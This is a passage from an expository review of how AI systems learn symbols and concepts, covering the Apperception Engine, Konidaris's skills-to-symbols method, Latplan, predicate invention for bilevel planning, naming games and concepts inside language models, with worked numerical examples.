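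All these systems receive their basic predicates from people. In an example from *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), the learner starts with `zero` and `succ`, the step of one, and invents `succ2`, a step of two, to define even numbers. A kitchen robot that had `on` and `plate` could similarly invent a predicate for a plate resting on another plate, which is most of what it needs for `stack`. But if its basic facts do not distinguish a slippery mug from an ordinary one, no combination of them will, so it could not invent a predicate for the slippery glaze without going back to the camera image.

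### The Apperception Engine

The Apperception Engine is a program that looks for rules to explain how a series of sensor readings changes over time. "Apperception", a term from the philosophers Leibniz and Kant, here means making sense of perceptions by uniting them into a coherent whole. Like the systems above, the first version of the engine needed another system to sort its input into discrete categories, which Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) call a "fundamental limitation" in *Making sense of raw input*. Their second version learns the categories and the rules together.

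A theory in the engine consists of initial facts, rules and constraints. Some rules derive further facts about the present moment, while others determine what will be true at the next. A fact stays true until something incompatible with it becomes true. A theory explains the readings if running it from the initial facts reproduces every reading. The engine searches for the shortest theory that does this and meets several conditions inspired by Kant. For example, relations must connect all the objects, directly or indirectly, and every rule must apply to all objects of the relevant type at all times.

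To include perception, Evans and colleagues used a *binary neural network*, in which every weight and every unit's output is 0 or 1. A unit with n inputs is active if at least half of them match its weights:

Σ 1[xᵢ = wᵢ] ≥ ⌈n/2⌉

The sum counts the matches, and the brackets on the right mean "round up". Suppose a unit has the weights 1, 0, 1 and therefore needs two matches. The input 1, 1, 1 matches in the first and last places, so the unit is active. The input 0, 1, 1 matches only in the last place, so the unit is inactive.

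Since everything in such a network is either 0 or 1, a logic program can describe it completely. Each weight becomes an unknown fact, such as "the second weight of this unit is 1". The program also contains the unknown rules of the theory, and a solver searches for weights and rules that fit together. The rules can therefore influence perception. If putting two inputs in the same class would let a simple rule explain the readings, the solver can choose weights that do so. The network may also leave an input undecided between two classes, in which case the theory determines the class.

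### Two classes or one

Evans and colleagues illustrate the method with the sequence ababab. The engine never receives the letters. Each a appears as either 00 or 01, and each b as either 10 or 11, so the input might be 00, 10, 01, 11, 01, 10. People tell the engine that each code has two bits and that there are two classes, p and q. It has to work out which codes belong together and what rule they follow. It scores each solution by

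−(size of the theory) − Σ log₂(number of codes in the item's class)

where the sum covers every item in the sequence. The size is the number of individual statements in the initial facts and rules. The second part is the number of bits needed to specify which code of its class each item is.

The intended solution puts 00 and 01 in p, and 10 and 11 in q. Its theory has one initial fact, that the sequence starts in p, and two rules, that q follows p and that p follows q. Each rule contains two statements, so the theory's size is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Each class has two codes, so each item takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the score is −5 − 6 = −11.

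A simpler solution puts all four codes in p. Nothing then changes, so the theory needs only the initial fact. But each item now takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the score is −1 − 12 = −13, and the engine ranks the two-class solution higher.

The result depends on the length of the sequence. If all four codes occur in a sequence of length n, two classes score −5 − n and one class scores −1 − 2n.

| Length | Two classes | One class |
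|---|---|---|
| 4 | −9 | −9 |
| 6 | −11 | −13 |
| 8 | −13 | −17 |
| 12 | −17 | −25 |

The two solutions tie at length 4, and each further item increases the finer theory's advantage by one bit. With fewer than four items, the single class scores better because there is too little evidence to justify the rules.

This is another form of the preference for compression, and people again choose the conversion rate, here one bit per statement. If each statement counted as two bits, the two theories would tie at length 8, and a sequence of six items would favour the single class. But the finer theory is preferred at either rate once the sequence is long enough, so more data can make up for a poor choice of rate. In the example of the four dishes, though, the choice between centimetres and metres would matter however many dishes there were.

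Evans and colleagues treat all settings of the network's weights as equally likely, so the score includes no penalty for the weights. An odd grouping of codes therefore scores as well as a natural one if it leads to equally short rules and classes of the same size.

### Digits, Sokoban and unmarked bits

In the first of three experiments, Evans and colleagues took ten number sequences from puzzles by Hofstadter, who also worked on Copycat, and replaced each number with a picture of a handwritten digit. They deliberately included unclear digits. The engine relied on a network that was already trained to recognize the ten digits and whose weights stayed frozen, so it did not learn the perceptual categories in this experiment. For each picture, the network listed every digit with a probability above 0.1, and the engine chose among them while it searched for the rules. The engine was given one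 predicate for the value of a sensor and one for the next number, and it invented the others.

The hardest sequence was 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1. The network gave the last picture a higher probability of being a 6 than a 1, but the engine chose 1. It had found a theory in which a reader cycles through three cells. Two of them always contain 1, and the number in the third goes up by one at each visit. No comparably simple theory put a 6 at the end.

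The engine handled a few unclear pictures well, but its accuracy fell sharply when there were ten in a sequence of about twelve. Evans and colleagues compared it with an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, which received the same classifier's output. The LSTM lost less accuracy than the engine as the number of unclear pictures rose, and more training made it robust to them. It learned easy patterns such as 0, 1, 0, 1 but failed on sequences in which a number kept rising. However, it had only 10 hidden units and had not been given the relation between a number and the next one.

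In the second experiment, the engine did learn categories from images. The images came from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The engine received the player's moves and black-and-white images of 20 × 20 pixels, with some pixels flipped at random. The binary network had to sort each 5 × 5 square of pixels into a type, and the types turned out to be empty, man and block. At the same time, the solver had to find rules for how the moves changed the positions.

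From one game of 17 images, the engine learned a theory with 12 rules. Four describe how the man moves, four define invented predicates, and four use these predicates to move the blocks. In words, the two rules for pushing a block south are:

- If the man is in one cell, block Y is in the cell below, and the move is south, then `p3(Y)`.
- If `p3(Y)`, then at the next step Y is one cell further down.

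`p3` therefore means "is being pushed south". None of the rules refers to the size of the grid or the number of blocks, so they work on every Sokoban map. However, they don't specify when a move is allowed. For example, they don't include the constraint that the man cannot push a block into another block.

The engine was less reliable than this example suggests. Evans and colleagues tried ten recorded games. In three of them, the theory predicted every remaining step correctly, but only one of those three theories was right for all maps. Most of the games did not contain enough information. If the man never pushes a block south, for instance, the images can't show what happens when he does. In a comparison with the engine, two LSTMs improved with more training games but levelled off before reaching perfect accuracy. The engine reached it with a single game, which *Apperception*, a book chapter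 about the same experiment, describes as "carefully-chosen".

In the third experiment, the engine also wasn't given information about how to divide up the input. Evans and colleagues took sequences such as aabbaabb, replaced each letter with a random code, and joined the codes into one string of bits with no boundaries. In one example the codes had three bits, and 011 could stand for either letter. The engine tried different code lengths and numbers of classes and kept the solution with the best score. With two bits and three classes, it put everything in one class that never changed. With three bits and two classes, it recovered the pattern ppqqppqq and invented two more predicates to count the repetitions.

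The best-scoring solution predicted the rest of the sequence correctly in all six tests. LSTMs trained on a single sequence learned only two or three of the six patterns, and their accuracy did not reliably indicate the right code length.

### What people still supply

The engine starts with a *type signature*, which lists the kinds of object and the predicates it can use, but it can add to this list. People supplied different amounts of help in the three experiments.

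| | Digit pictures | Sokoban | Strings of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | Ten, with a trained classifier | Chosen by people, or found by trying several | Found by trying several |
| Division of the input | One picture per step | Squares of 5 × 5 pixels | Found by trying several code lengths |
| Type signature | A sensor and the integers, with predicates for a value and the next number | Cells, objects and moves, with predicates for positions and neighbouring cells | One sensor, with a predicate for each class |

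In the last two experiments, nobody gave the engine a list like `cup`, `bowl` and `plate`, which is an advance over the perception-to-symbol pipeline. But the grid made the task much easier in Sokoban, because each square contained one whole object or nothing, so the network never had to find an object's edges. In a photograph of a crowded draining rack, a robot would have to work out where one cup ends and the next begins before it could sort them.

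The method also requires a great deal of computation. Finding the Sokoban theory took 48 hours and 5 GB of memory on an ordinary four-core desktop computer. Each image had only 400 binary pixels, compared with the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph. A faster computer would help only a little, because the problem given to the solver grows exponentially with the length of the theory. In 2021, Evans and colleagues expected even Atari games such as Pac-Man to require substantial further research.

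The rules must also have no exceptions or randomness, and they can refer only to discrete states. Such rules describe a plate reasonably well, since it is either on the table or not, but not the movement of soup in a carried bowl.

### Symbols from gradient training

Neural networks usually learn through gradients, which handle large amounts of data far better than logic solvers do. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele et al., 2022) uses gradients to learn symbols and a rule together. Like DeepProbLog, the system learns from pairs of handwritten digits and their sums, but it isn't given the rule for addition. A network assigns each image one of several meaningless symbols, and the system also learns a table that gives an answer for each pair of symbols. Its confidence in an answer is the lowest score among the choices that led to it, and training raises this confidence for right answers and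 lowers it for wrong ones.

If the training data cover every sum, the answers determine which digits belong together. If the network gave 3s and 4s the same symbol, the table would have the same answer for 3 + 0 and 4 + 0, and one of them would be wrong. With ten symbols, the only remaining choice is which symbol goes with which digit. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible assignments, and they all work equally well because the system can learn a table to match each one. In DeepProbLog, all but one of these assignments would be wrong, because its rule fixes the number that each symbol stands for.

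A table has to list every case, so it needs 100 entries for two symbols with ten values each and a million for six such symbols. The rules that the Apperception Engine found for Sokoban, in contrast, stay the same length on any map.

Other methods learn discrete codes without labels or rules. The best known is the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). An encoder network turns each part of an image into a vector, and the system replaces that vector with the nearest one in a learned list, the *codebook*. For example, if the codebook contains (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0). A decoder network then redraws the image from the codebook entries alone. Training reduces the errors in the redrawn image and moves each encoder vector and the entry that replaced it closer together. People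 choose the size of the codebook, but not what each entry stands for. Later image generators, including OpenAI's first DALL·E (2021), produced pictures as sequences of codes like these.

Codes that work well for redrawing a picture may work poorly as symbols for rules. In Sokoban, one of the LSTMs passed its predictions through nearly discrete codes, which it learned by predicting the next image. Evans and colleagues found that these codes roughly matched the board, but the network represented the large blocks best and possibly ignored the smaller man. The man covers few pixels, so leaving him out causes only a small error in the image, but rules about pushing don't work without him.

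Networks can still reason with such codes. In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a VQ-VAE on written chains of reasoning and replaced the early steps of each chain with its codes. Language models trained on the mixture of codes and text outperformed the comparison models on logic and mathematics problems and produced shorter chains. But no explicit rule mentions the codes, so it is harder to work out what a code means than what `p3` means.

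### When does an invented token count as a concept?

Evans and colleagues take their answer from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom holds that someone understands a concept if she knows when to apply it and what follows from applying it. A parrot that has learned to say "red" when it sees red things meets only the first condition, because it does not know that a red thing isn't also blue. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows everything about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary meets only the second condition, because she could not recognize red the first time she saw it.

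An image classifier is like the parrot in that it labels what it senses but draws no conclusions from the labels. A planner without a camera can reason with its symbols but, like Mary, has never sensed what they describe. The Apperception Engine combines a network that applies predicates to pixels with rules that draw conclusions from them. Its predicate `p3` groups blocks into a category and also helps predict where they will go. The concept is still very narrow, because it contains nothing about weight or friction.

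Evans and colleagues hold that an invented predicate's role in the rules and constraints entirely determines its meaning. But different things can fill the same role. In the theory of ababab, q follows p and p follows q. Swapping p and q leaves these two rules unchanged, so the rules alone can't distinguish p from q. The network distinguishes them by assigning 00 and 01 to p.

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that all we learn from science about the physical world is its structure. Newman replied that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so someone who claims only that the world has that structure is claiming little more than that it contains enough things.

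The objection is not a serious problem for `p3`. Its rules refer to positions, which the network reads from the pixels, and to the player's moves. Together these determine which blocks `p3` is true of. The objection is more serious when a theory refers to something that the sensors do not detect.

Evans and colleagues give an example with two sensors, a and b. Each repeats a cycle of two steps on and one step off, but they switch off at different times. One theory explains this with three hidden states that each sensor passes through in turn. Another adds an unobserved third sensor, c, and passes the on and off values round a ring from a to b to c and back to a. The second theory is shorter, with 12 statements against 16, so the engine would choose it. But both theories predict the same readings for a and b forever, so watching the sensors longer can't show whether c exists.

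Interfering with the sensors could at least rule out one of the theories. Suppose someone forces sensor a off when it would normally be on. Sensor b will turn off at the next step if the values travel round a ring, but will carry on as before if each sensor follows its own cycle.

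## Symbols built from what an agent can do

Actions such as forcing a sensor off can help a robot decide between two theories. They can also give it a reason to put a category boundary in one place rather than another. If its gripper opens to 10 cm, for example, it can lift a dish 9 cm wide but not one 11 cm wide, so it has a reason to separate dishes at 10 cm. Measuring the dishes alone would not give it that reason. A robot that records which lifts succeed can also learn a category of liftable things that excludes the slippery mugs, if its camera detects the sheen of their glaze.

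Brooks also started from what robots do, but he avoided symbols. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out which symbols a planner needs, given the actions a robot can already perform.

### Where a skill can start and where it ends

A *skill* is a control program that runs to completion by itself, such as one for grasping a handle or driving to a cupboard. A *state* is everything a robot's sensors register at one moment, which may be thousands of numbers. Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as the name of a set of states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to that set.

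Suppose a robot has two skills, `pick_up_key` and `open_chest`. Only two of its measurements matter here: the distance d from the gripper to the key, in centimetres, and the angle a of the chest's lid, in degrees.

| Skill | Can start when | Result | Leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pick_up_key` | d is between 5 and 300 | d is between 0 and 1 | a |
| `open_chest` | d is below 2 and a is below 3 | a is between 80 and 95 | d |

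The robot starts with d = 120 and a = 0, and the plan is to pick up the key and then open the chest. The starting state meets the condition for `pick_up_key`. Afterwards d is between 0 and 1, and a is still 0. Every state in that range meets the condition for `open_chest`, so the plan will work. The opposite order fails immediately, because `open_chest` requires d to be below 2 and d starts at 120.

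The same check works for a plan of any length. Let Z₀ be the set of states in which the robot might start, and Zᵢ the set in which it might be after the i-th skill. The robot can certainly carry out all n skills if and only if

Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Start(skill i), for every i from 1 to n

where ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". An overlap is not enough. If a clumsier grip left the key dangling up to 4 cm from the gripper, some outcomes would allow the robot to open the chest and others would not.

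The planner needs names for just four sets of states, which a person might call "key in reach", "key held", "chest closed" and "chest open". The rules are then short:

```
pick_up_key: needs key_in_reach
             makes key_held true and key_in_reach false
open_chest:  needs key_held and chest_closed
             makes chest_open true and chest_closed false
```

After this, the planner no longer needs the measurements. It has no symbol for the colour of the key or for the difference between a lid at 82 degrees and one at 94, because neither affects which skill can run next.

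### What the result proves

Konidaris and colleagues prove that a representation is enough to determine whether any plan is feasible if it can express where each skill can start and be used to calculate the set of states that results from running it. They argue that these abilities are also necessary, since any other correct test has to give the same answers. The representation can still leave out some details. In one of their simulations, a hand stops slightly to the left or right of a button, depending on where it came from. It can press the button from either position, so a single symbol can cover both.

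This gives a vocabulary a firmer basis than in most perception-to-symbol pipelines, where people pick the symbols by intuition and find out later whether they left something out. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the sets are easy to learn or describe. If a skill took each starting state to a different, unrelated outcome, a planner would gain nothing from symbols. Planning with symbols works best when skills act like funnels, bringing many different starting states to a few similar outcomes. Even then, the list of rules can be exponentially longer than the list of skills in the worst case.

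Real skills also fail sometimes, so Konidaris and colleagues extended the method from sets to probability distributions. If 70% of the clumsy grip's outcomes left the key within 2 cm, the planner would give the plan a 70% chance of reaching the point where the robot can open the chest.

### A game and a robot

The first test of this version used a computer game in which a player has to find a key, unlock a door, take some treasure and return to the start. The program had nine skills, such as climbing a ladder or jumping left, and nine measurements, such as the positions of the player and the key. It ran randomly chosen skills 4,000 times, recording the state before and after each one, and built 30 symbols and 345 rules from these records. With these, a standard planner found a solution in less than a fifth of a second. A solution takes at least 42 uses of the skills, or about 3,800 basic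 moves. Some rules described climbing down from places filled with concrete, but they did no harm because the player could never reach those places.

The second test used a two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler and a bottle. A switch controlled a light inside the cupboard, and when the light was on, it was too bright for the robot to detect the bottle there. The open cupboard door blocked the switch, and the robot needed both hands free to open either container. Nobody wrote these constraints into the planner. The robot's data were depth images, its position and its joint angles, which the researchers' software compressed to 30 numbers per state.

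After 167 runs of its skills, the robot had learned a set of rules that covered all these constraints. The planner found a plan for moving the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard in five milliseconds. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door, then went back for the bottle.

A few of the learned rules were wrong. One gave a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, because of a distortion in a single recording. The researchers also helped the robot by choosing the 167 runs by hand to cover the relevant situations and by giving it a simple memory for things that were out of view. Konidaris and colleagues call the demonstration very limited. Still, it shows that a robot can build a working vocabulary from sensor data without a list of symbols from people, which the Apperception Engine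 had done only for small black-and-white images and strings of bits.

### Where the skills come from

The main assumption is that the robot already has its skills. A programmer who writes `open_cupboard` has decided that cupboards matter and roughly what counts as open, so some of the vocabulary still comes from the programmer. But the programmer contributes less than with an ordinary planner. For example, the person who wrote the bottle robot's skill for picking things up did not have to foresee that the skill would depend on a light switch.

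Several projects try to relax this assumption. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connects the procedure to a robot architecture that discovers its own goals and learns skills for reaching them. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, proposes a loop in which an agent learns some skills, builds symbols for them, and then uses those symbols to learn more abstract skills.

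Learning can also go from symbols to skills. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022), people supply the predicates, and the robot learns from demonstrations how to make them true, for example how to get from an empty hand to one holding a stick. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns both the symbols and the skills from demonstrations, though people still decide what to demonstrate.

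### Latplan and its unstable symbols

Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, describe Latplan, which learns symbols for planning without being told what actions exist. Its training data are pairs of pictures that show a puzzle before and after a legal move, with no label for the move. It works in three stages:

- **States.** As in a VQ-VAE, an encoder compresses each picture and a decoder redraws it, but here the code between them is a string of bits. Training gradually pushes each value in the code towards 0 or 1, and each bit then serves as a symbol that is true or false.
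- **Actions.** Another network receives the bits from before and after a move. It has to reproduce the "after" bits from the "before" bits and one of 128 labels. Since the "before" bits are available anyway, the label only has to carry what changed, so one label can stand for the same move in many different positions. Further networks learn to reject illegal moves and impossible positions.
- **Planning.** A user supplies a picture of the start and a picture of the goal. Latplan encodes both, searches for a sequence of moves between them, and decodes each step into a picture that a person can check.

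Asai and Fukunaga tested Latplan on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, and on LightsOut, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. They made each problem by taking 7 or 14 random steps from the solved state. The table shows how many out of 100 problems Latplan solved within three minutes.

| Puzzle | 7 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle with handwritten digits | 72 | 6 |
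| 8-puzzle made from a photograph of a mandrill | 100 | 9 |
| 8-puzzle made from a photograph of a spider | 94 | 29 |
| LightsOut | 100 | 59 |
| LightsOut with a distorted picture | 96 | 75 |

An ordinary planner solves such puzzles easily if someone describes them in symbols, so Latplan's achievement is solving them from pictures. The same program handled all five versions without any built-in notion of a tile or a light. Asai and Fukunaga attribute the failures to running out of time, because each search step requires many calls to the networks. With a complete list of legal moves in place of the learned ones, Latplan solved even an 8-puzzle that requires 31 steps. This suggests that the bits were good enough and that the learned moves limited the results.

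The bits also have a weakness, which Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, call the symbol stability problem. The encoder may produce more bits than the decoder needs to redraw the picture. The decoder doesn't use the spare bits, so training doesn't hold them at 0 or 1, and they can change at random each time the encoder processes the same picture. With ten spare bits, one picture can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different codes.

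A planner treats every code as a different situation, so it may explore the same position many times without detecting the repetition. It may also miss a solution if one move leads to one code for a position and the next move starts from another code for the same position. Using fewer bits to fix this is risky, because with too few the network can't redraw the picture. Asai and Kajino instead add a penalty that pushes unused bits to 0, and they report that this made the symbols more stable and raised Latplan's success rate.

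Asai and Fukunaga criticize earlier work by Konidaris and colleagues for starting from quantities that already had a meaning, such as the distance to an object or the light level. This criticism applies less to the bottle robot, which started from depth images. Latplan also depends on favourable data. According to a later paper on the system, with the same title (2021), Latplan needs examples sampled evenly from the whole environment, which are often hard to get, and the researchers tested it only where the picture shows everything relevant.

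The two methods also keep different information. Latplan learns bits that let it redraw pictures, so they may leave out a small key, much as the codes learned from Sokoban images may have left out the man. A robot that builds its symbols from its skills will represent the key if a skill depends on it, and can leave out the background.

### Choosing predicates for a planner

A system can also learn symbols that help it predict the result of an action. *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, a survey by Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues, describes one such system, called DeepSym. Its network receives a picture of a scene and an action, and has to predict the resulting change through a narrow layer of bits. Objects that respond alike to the robot's actions get the same bits, so a ball and a cylinder lying on its side can share a category although they look different. In tabletop experiments, the categories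 corresponded to properties such as "rollable" and "insertable", and the robot used them to plan how to build towers.

Ugur and colleagues point out that symbols that predict single steps well may still be poor for planning many steps ahead. Some researchers, including Silver and colleagues in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2023), therefore score symbols by their effect on the planner. In bilevel planning, a symbolic planner proposes a sequence of actions, and a second program looks for exact positions and movements that carry it out. If the predicates leave out something important, the symbolic planner proposes many sequences that the second program can't carry out.

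Suppose a one-handed robot has to put three cups on a shelf, and its only predicate is `on_shelf`. The planner may propose picking up all three cups before putting any down, because nothing in its vocabulary rules this out. Adding `hand_empty` as a condition for picking up a cup removes all such plans, whereas adding `cup_is_blue` makes the rules longer without removing any.

Silver and colleagues' method generates candidate predicates from a small grammar, for example by setting a threshold on a measurement or negating an existing predicate. It then adds candidates one at a time, keeping those that improve a score. Because running the full planner for every candidate would take too long, the score only estimates how much work the planner would have to do, using demonstrations to gauge which symbolic plans are likely to succeed. In four simulated robot environments, the learned predicates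 let the planner solve new tasks quickly and did better than six alternative methods.

The method depends more on people than the bottle robot did in one respect. Ugur and colleagues object that such work defines new predicates in terms of high-level ones that people have already supplied, which may be unrealistic for a robot that has to keep learning throughout its life. But a predicate applies to any suitable object, while the bottle robot's symbols apply only to particular things in one room. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries objects around an office building. With their method, the robot would have to learn about each object in each place separately, so 20 objects and 10 places would mean 200 combinations.

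Vision-language models have since become another source of candidate predicates. In *VisualPredicator* (2024), Liang and colleagues had a model write predicates as short programs that can query a picture. The robot tries out plans and invents further predicates as it gathers experience. Liang and colleagues report that in five simulated settings their method needed less experience and coped better with unfamiliar tasks than the methods they compared it with, including hierarchical reinforcement learning.

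In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye and colleagues (2025) start with a few short demonstrations and a set of skills. A vision-language model proposes many predicates and judges from camera images whether each is true. An optimization program then keeps a small subset useful for planning. They report that the robot could pursue new goals with new objects, and that its plans could be much longer than the demonstrations. A later paper, *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026), covers learning symbols from a robot's own handling of objects.

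The model contributes distinctions that people have found worth naming, and the planning score filters out those that make no difference to the task. But the model is unlikely to propose a predicate for the slippery glaze, which a robot could discover from its own failed lifts, so combining the two methods could be useful.

### Words that agents settle between themselves

Robots that work together, unlike a robot that works alone, need to use the same symbols for the same things. Steels studied how they could agree on symbols without being given a shared vocabulary. His claim that the symbol grounding problem is solved rests largely on experiments with *naming games*, in which agents invent words and adjust them through use.

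In one version, two agents look at the same few objects. One agent, the speaker, picks an object and looks for a category that separates it from the rest. Suppose the agents measure height on a scale from 0 to 1, and two mugs have heights of 0.3 and 0.8. Splitting the scale at 0.5 tells them apart. If the heights are 0.6 and 0.8, both mugs fall in the upper half, so the speaker splits that half at 0.75 to get a finer category. The agents therefore make only the distinctions they have needed in some game.

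The speaker then says its word for the category, or invents one if it has none. The hearer points to the object it thinks the speaker means. If the hearer is right, both agents raise their score for that word and lower their scores for competing words. If the hearer is wrong, the speaker points to the intended object, and the hearer can adopt the word for a category that fits. Suppose an agent has scores of 0.6 for `wabu` and 0.5 for `tilo`, both for tall things. After one successful game with `wabu`, the scores might be 0.7 and 0.4. The agent will then use `wabu` more often, so other agents hear it more often, and eventually the whole group uses it.

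Agents can succeed in the game without meaning the same thing by a word. If the tall mug is also the only red one, the speaker may use `wabu` for "tall" while the hearer takes it to mean "red", and the hearer will still point to the right mug. This is like a reasoning shortcut and has a similar remedy. A scene with a short red mug and a tall white one will expose the misunderstanding.

These experiments are good evidence for a limited version of Steels's claim. Agents can form categories and words that no person gave them, although people still supply the sensors and the method of splitting the scale. Müller's objection that people define success is weaker for robots that share a kitchen, because a robot that asks for a mug succeeds only if it gets the one it needs.

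In *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018) want to replace the symbol grounding problem with a "symbol emergence problem". They use "symbol" to mean a sign that people interpret, such as a word, a gesture or a traffic sign, rather than a token in a program. They object that Harnad's formulation rests on the assumptions of symbolic AI and leaves out how meanings vary between communities and change over time. They think a robot should learn a community's signs by interacting with its members and should be able to contribute new ones.

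They also call the physical symbol system hypothesis "simply wrong", because the brain probably works with continuous, distributed patterns of activity. That is a reason to doubt that intelligence requires discrete tokens, but it doesn't show that a robot should avoid them. The bottle robot's planner worked well with them.

Taniguchi and colleagues have a view of the origin of concepts similar to that of Konidaris and colleagues. They suggest that actions came before symbols in evolution. A jellyfish stings, pulls in and eats its prey without understanding what it is doing. An animal that can prepare the conditions for an action has begun to understand it. If it also generalizes over many cases, it forms a concept that includes the action's preconditions, variants and outcomes. Signs become attached to such concepts only at the end of this process.

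Ugur and colleagues review experiments in which a robot handles objects and records how they look and sound, while a person supplies words. A statistical model then groups the objects using all of these sources together. It can put a rattle and a quiet toy of the same shape in different groups because they sound different. Researchers have used the resulting categories mainly to infer one kind of information from another, such as what an object will sound like, rather than to make long plans.

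### When the goal changes

Categories that fit a robot's present skills may serve new goals badly. Suppose either of two keys opens the chest, and `pick_up_key` takes the nearer one. The robot's owner now asks for the red key. Konidaris and colleagues treat a goal as another set of states, so the planner checks whether the outcome "a key is in the gripper" lies inside the goal "the red key is in the gripper". It doesn't, because the key might be blue, so the planner finds no reliable plan. Yet the robot can fetch the red key whenever that one is nearer. To plan for this, it would have to split `pick_up_key` into two cases, which was unnecessary when either key would do.

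The bottle robot has a similar gap. It has symbols for the bottle being in the cooler and for holding the bottle, but none for the bottle being in the cupboard. It didn't need one in the experiment, where a bottle that was neither in the cooler nor in the gripper had to be in the cupboard. But if someone put a table in the room and left the bottle on it, the robot would follow its rules and go to the cupboard.

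New skills cause the same problem as new goals. Konidaris and colleagues compare two robots in the same room. One has skills for driving to the middle of each wall, so it needs symbols such as "at the left wall". The other follows the walls and stops at corners, so it needs symbols for the corners. A robot that switched skills would have to rebuild its vocabulary. It would also have to rebuild it in another room, a lack of generality that *Learning Portable Representations* describes as a major shortcoming of the method. James (2018) proposes symbols that describe the world relative to the agent, such as "there is a ladder above me" instead of a position on a map, so that they can carry over to new levels of the treasure game.

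The objection is weaker when the robot couldn't reach the new goal anyway. If it can only open a chest by throwing the lid wide open, a symbol for "half open" wouldn't help it leave the lid at 45 degrees. The problem arises when the robot can do what its owner wants, but its symbols group together outcomes that she needs to distinguish.

It can then build new symbols from old recordings, provided that they contain the relevant information. The bottle robot's recordings would not be enough for the red key, because depth images don't show colour. A robot that may be given new goals should therefore record more than its present skills require. Latplan preserves whatever it needs to redraw a picture, which is wasteful for a single task but useful when goals change. Athalye and colleagues' large pool of candidate predicates is similarly flexible, since a program can select a different subset for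 new tasks.

A shared language helps too, because its words reflect the purposes of many people. The word "red" is useless for opening the chest, but people often use it to tell similar objects apart. A robot that has learned the word from its owner can split `pick_up_key` by colour the first time she asks for the red key.

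## Concepts formed inside large neural networks

A robot could learn the word "red", and thousands of others, from a large language model rather than from its owner. Engineers train such a model to predict text, without giving it a list of concepts like `cup`, `bowl` and `plate`, yet it can discuss whisks, stacks of plates and slippery glazes. This encourages the view that a large enough network forms whatever concepts it needs, and that engineers can therefore stop designing vocabularies.

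### The argument from what networks can do

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, make a careful argument related to this view, although it concerns the human mind rather than robots. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The classic evidence that people think with symbols is that they combine ideas systematically, produce new ones without limit and learn from few examples.
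2. Modern neural networks show comparable abilities when researchers judge them by the standards they apply to people.
3. These abilities are therefore no longer good evidence that people think with symbols.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and that the neural networks of the time did not guarantee this. Language models now rarely handle one such sentence and fail on the other, and they can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, such as a Shakespearean poem and a proof about prime numbers. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

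Learning from few examples is harder for networks. People learn a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while large language models are trained on trillions, and models trained on only as many words as a person hears or reads perform much worse. One partial solution is *meta-learning*, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems. If shape defines the category in every problem, the network learns to use shape for new categories too, and the same is true of colour. By choosing the problems, engineers therefore give the network an inductive bias, even if they never write down a symbol.

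Griffiths and colleagues caution that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as natural language, mathematics and computer code. This caveat matters more for robots than the argument itself does. The researchers suggest that symbols may describe the problem a mind or a network has to solve, even if its internal mechanism works differently.

Language models learned their categories partly from the people who wrote their training text, as CLIP did from people's captions. They show that engineers don't have to write a list of categories by hand, but not that a network would form the same categories if nobody had named them. A robot with a sensor that few people have written about has much less of this text to learn from.

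Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, separate concepts from symbols more sharply. They regard symbols mainly as tools for communication, which agents also use to guide their own reasoning and learning. Thinking itself, in their view, happens in patterns of neural activity. As evidence, they cite brain scans in which an English word, its Portuguese translation and a picture of the same thing produce very similar activity. On their account, a robot could have a concept of slippery mugs without a symbol for it, but would need the symbol to warn another robot.

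### Tokens and bytes

Language models still start from one fixed list. Before a model reads a text, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds the list of tokens from a body of text. It starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so it might add `cu` to the list and later `cup`. The statistics of the text determine which tokens are added, up to a list length that engineers choose.

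This list of tokens limits a model much less than a planner's vocabulary limits a planner. The model can write about an object that has no token by combining several tokens, just as people spell new words with the same letters. But dividing the text poorly makes learning harder. Models that read tokens have trouble with individual letters, and the usual ways of dividing text suit English better than Chinese or DNA sequences.

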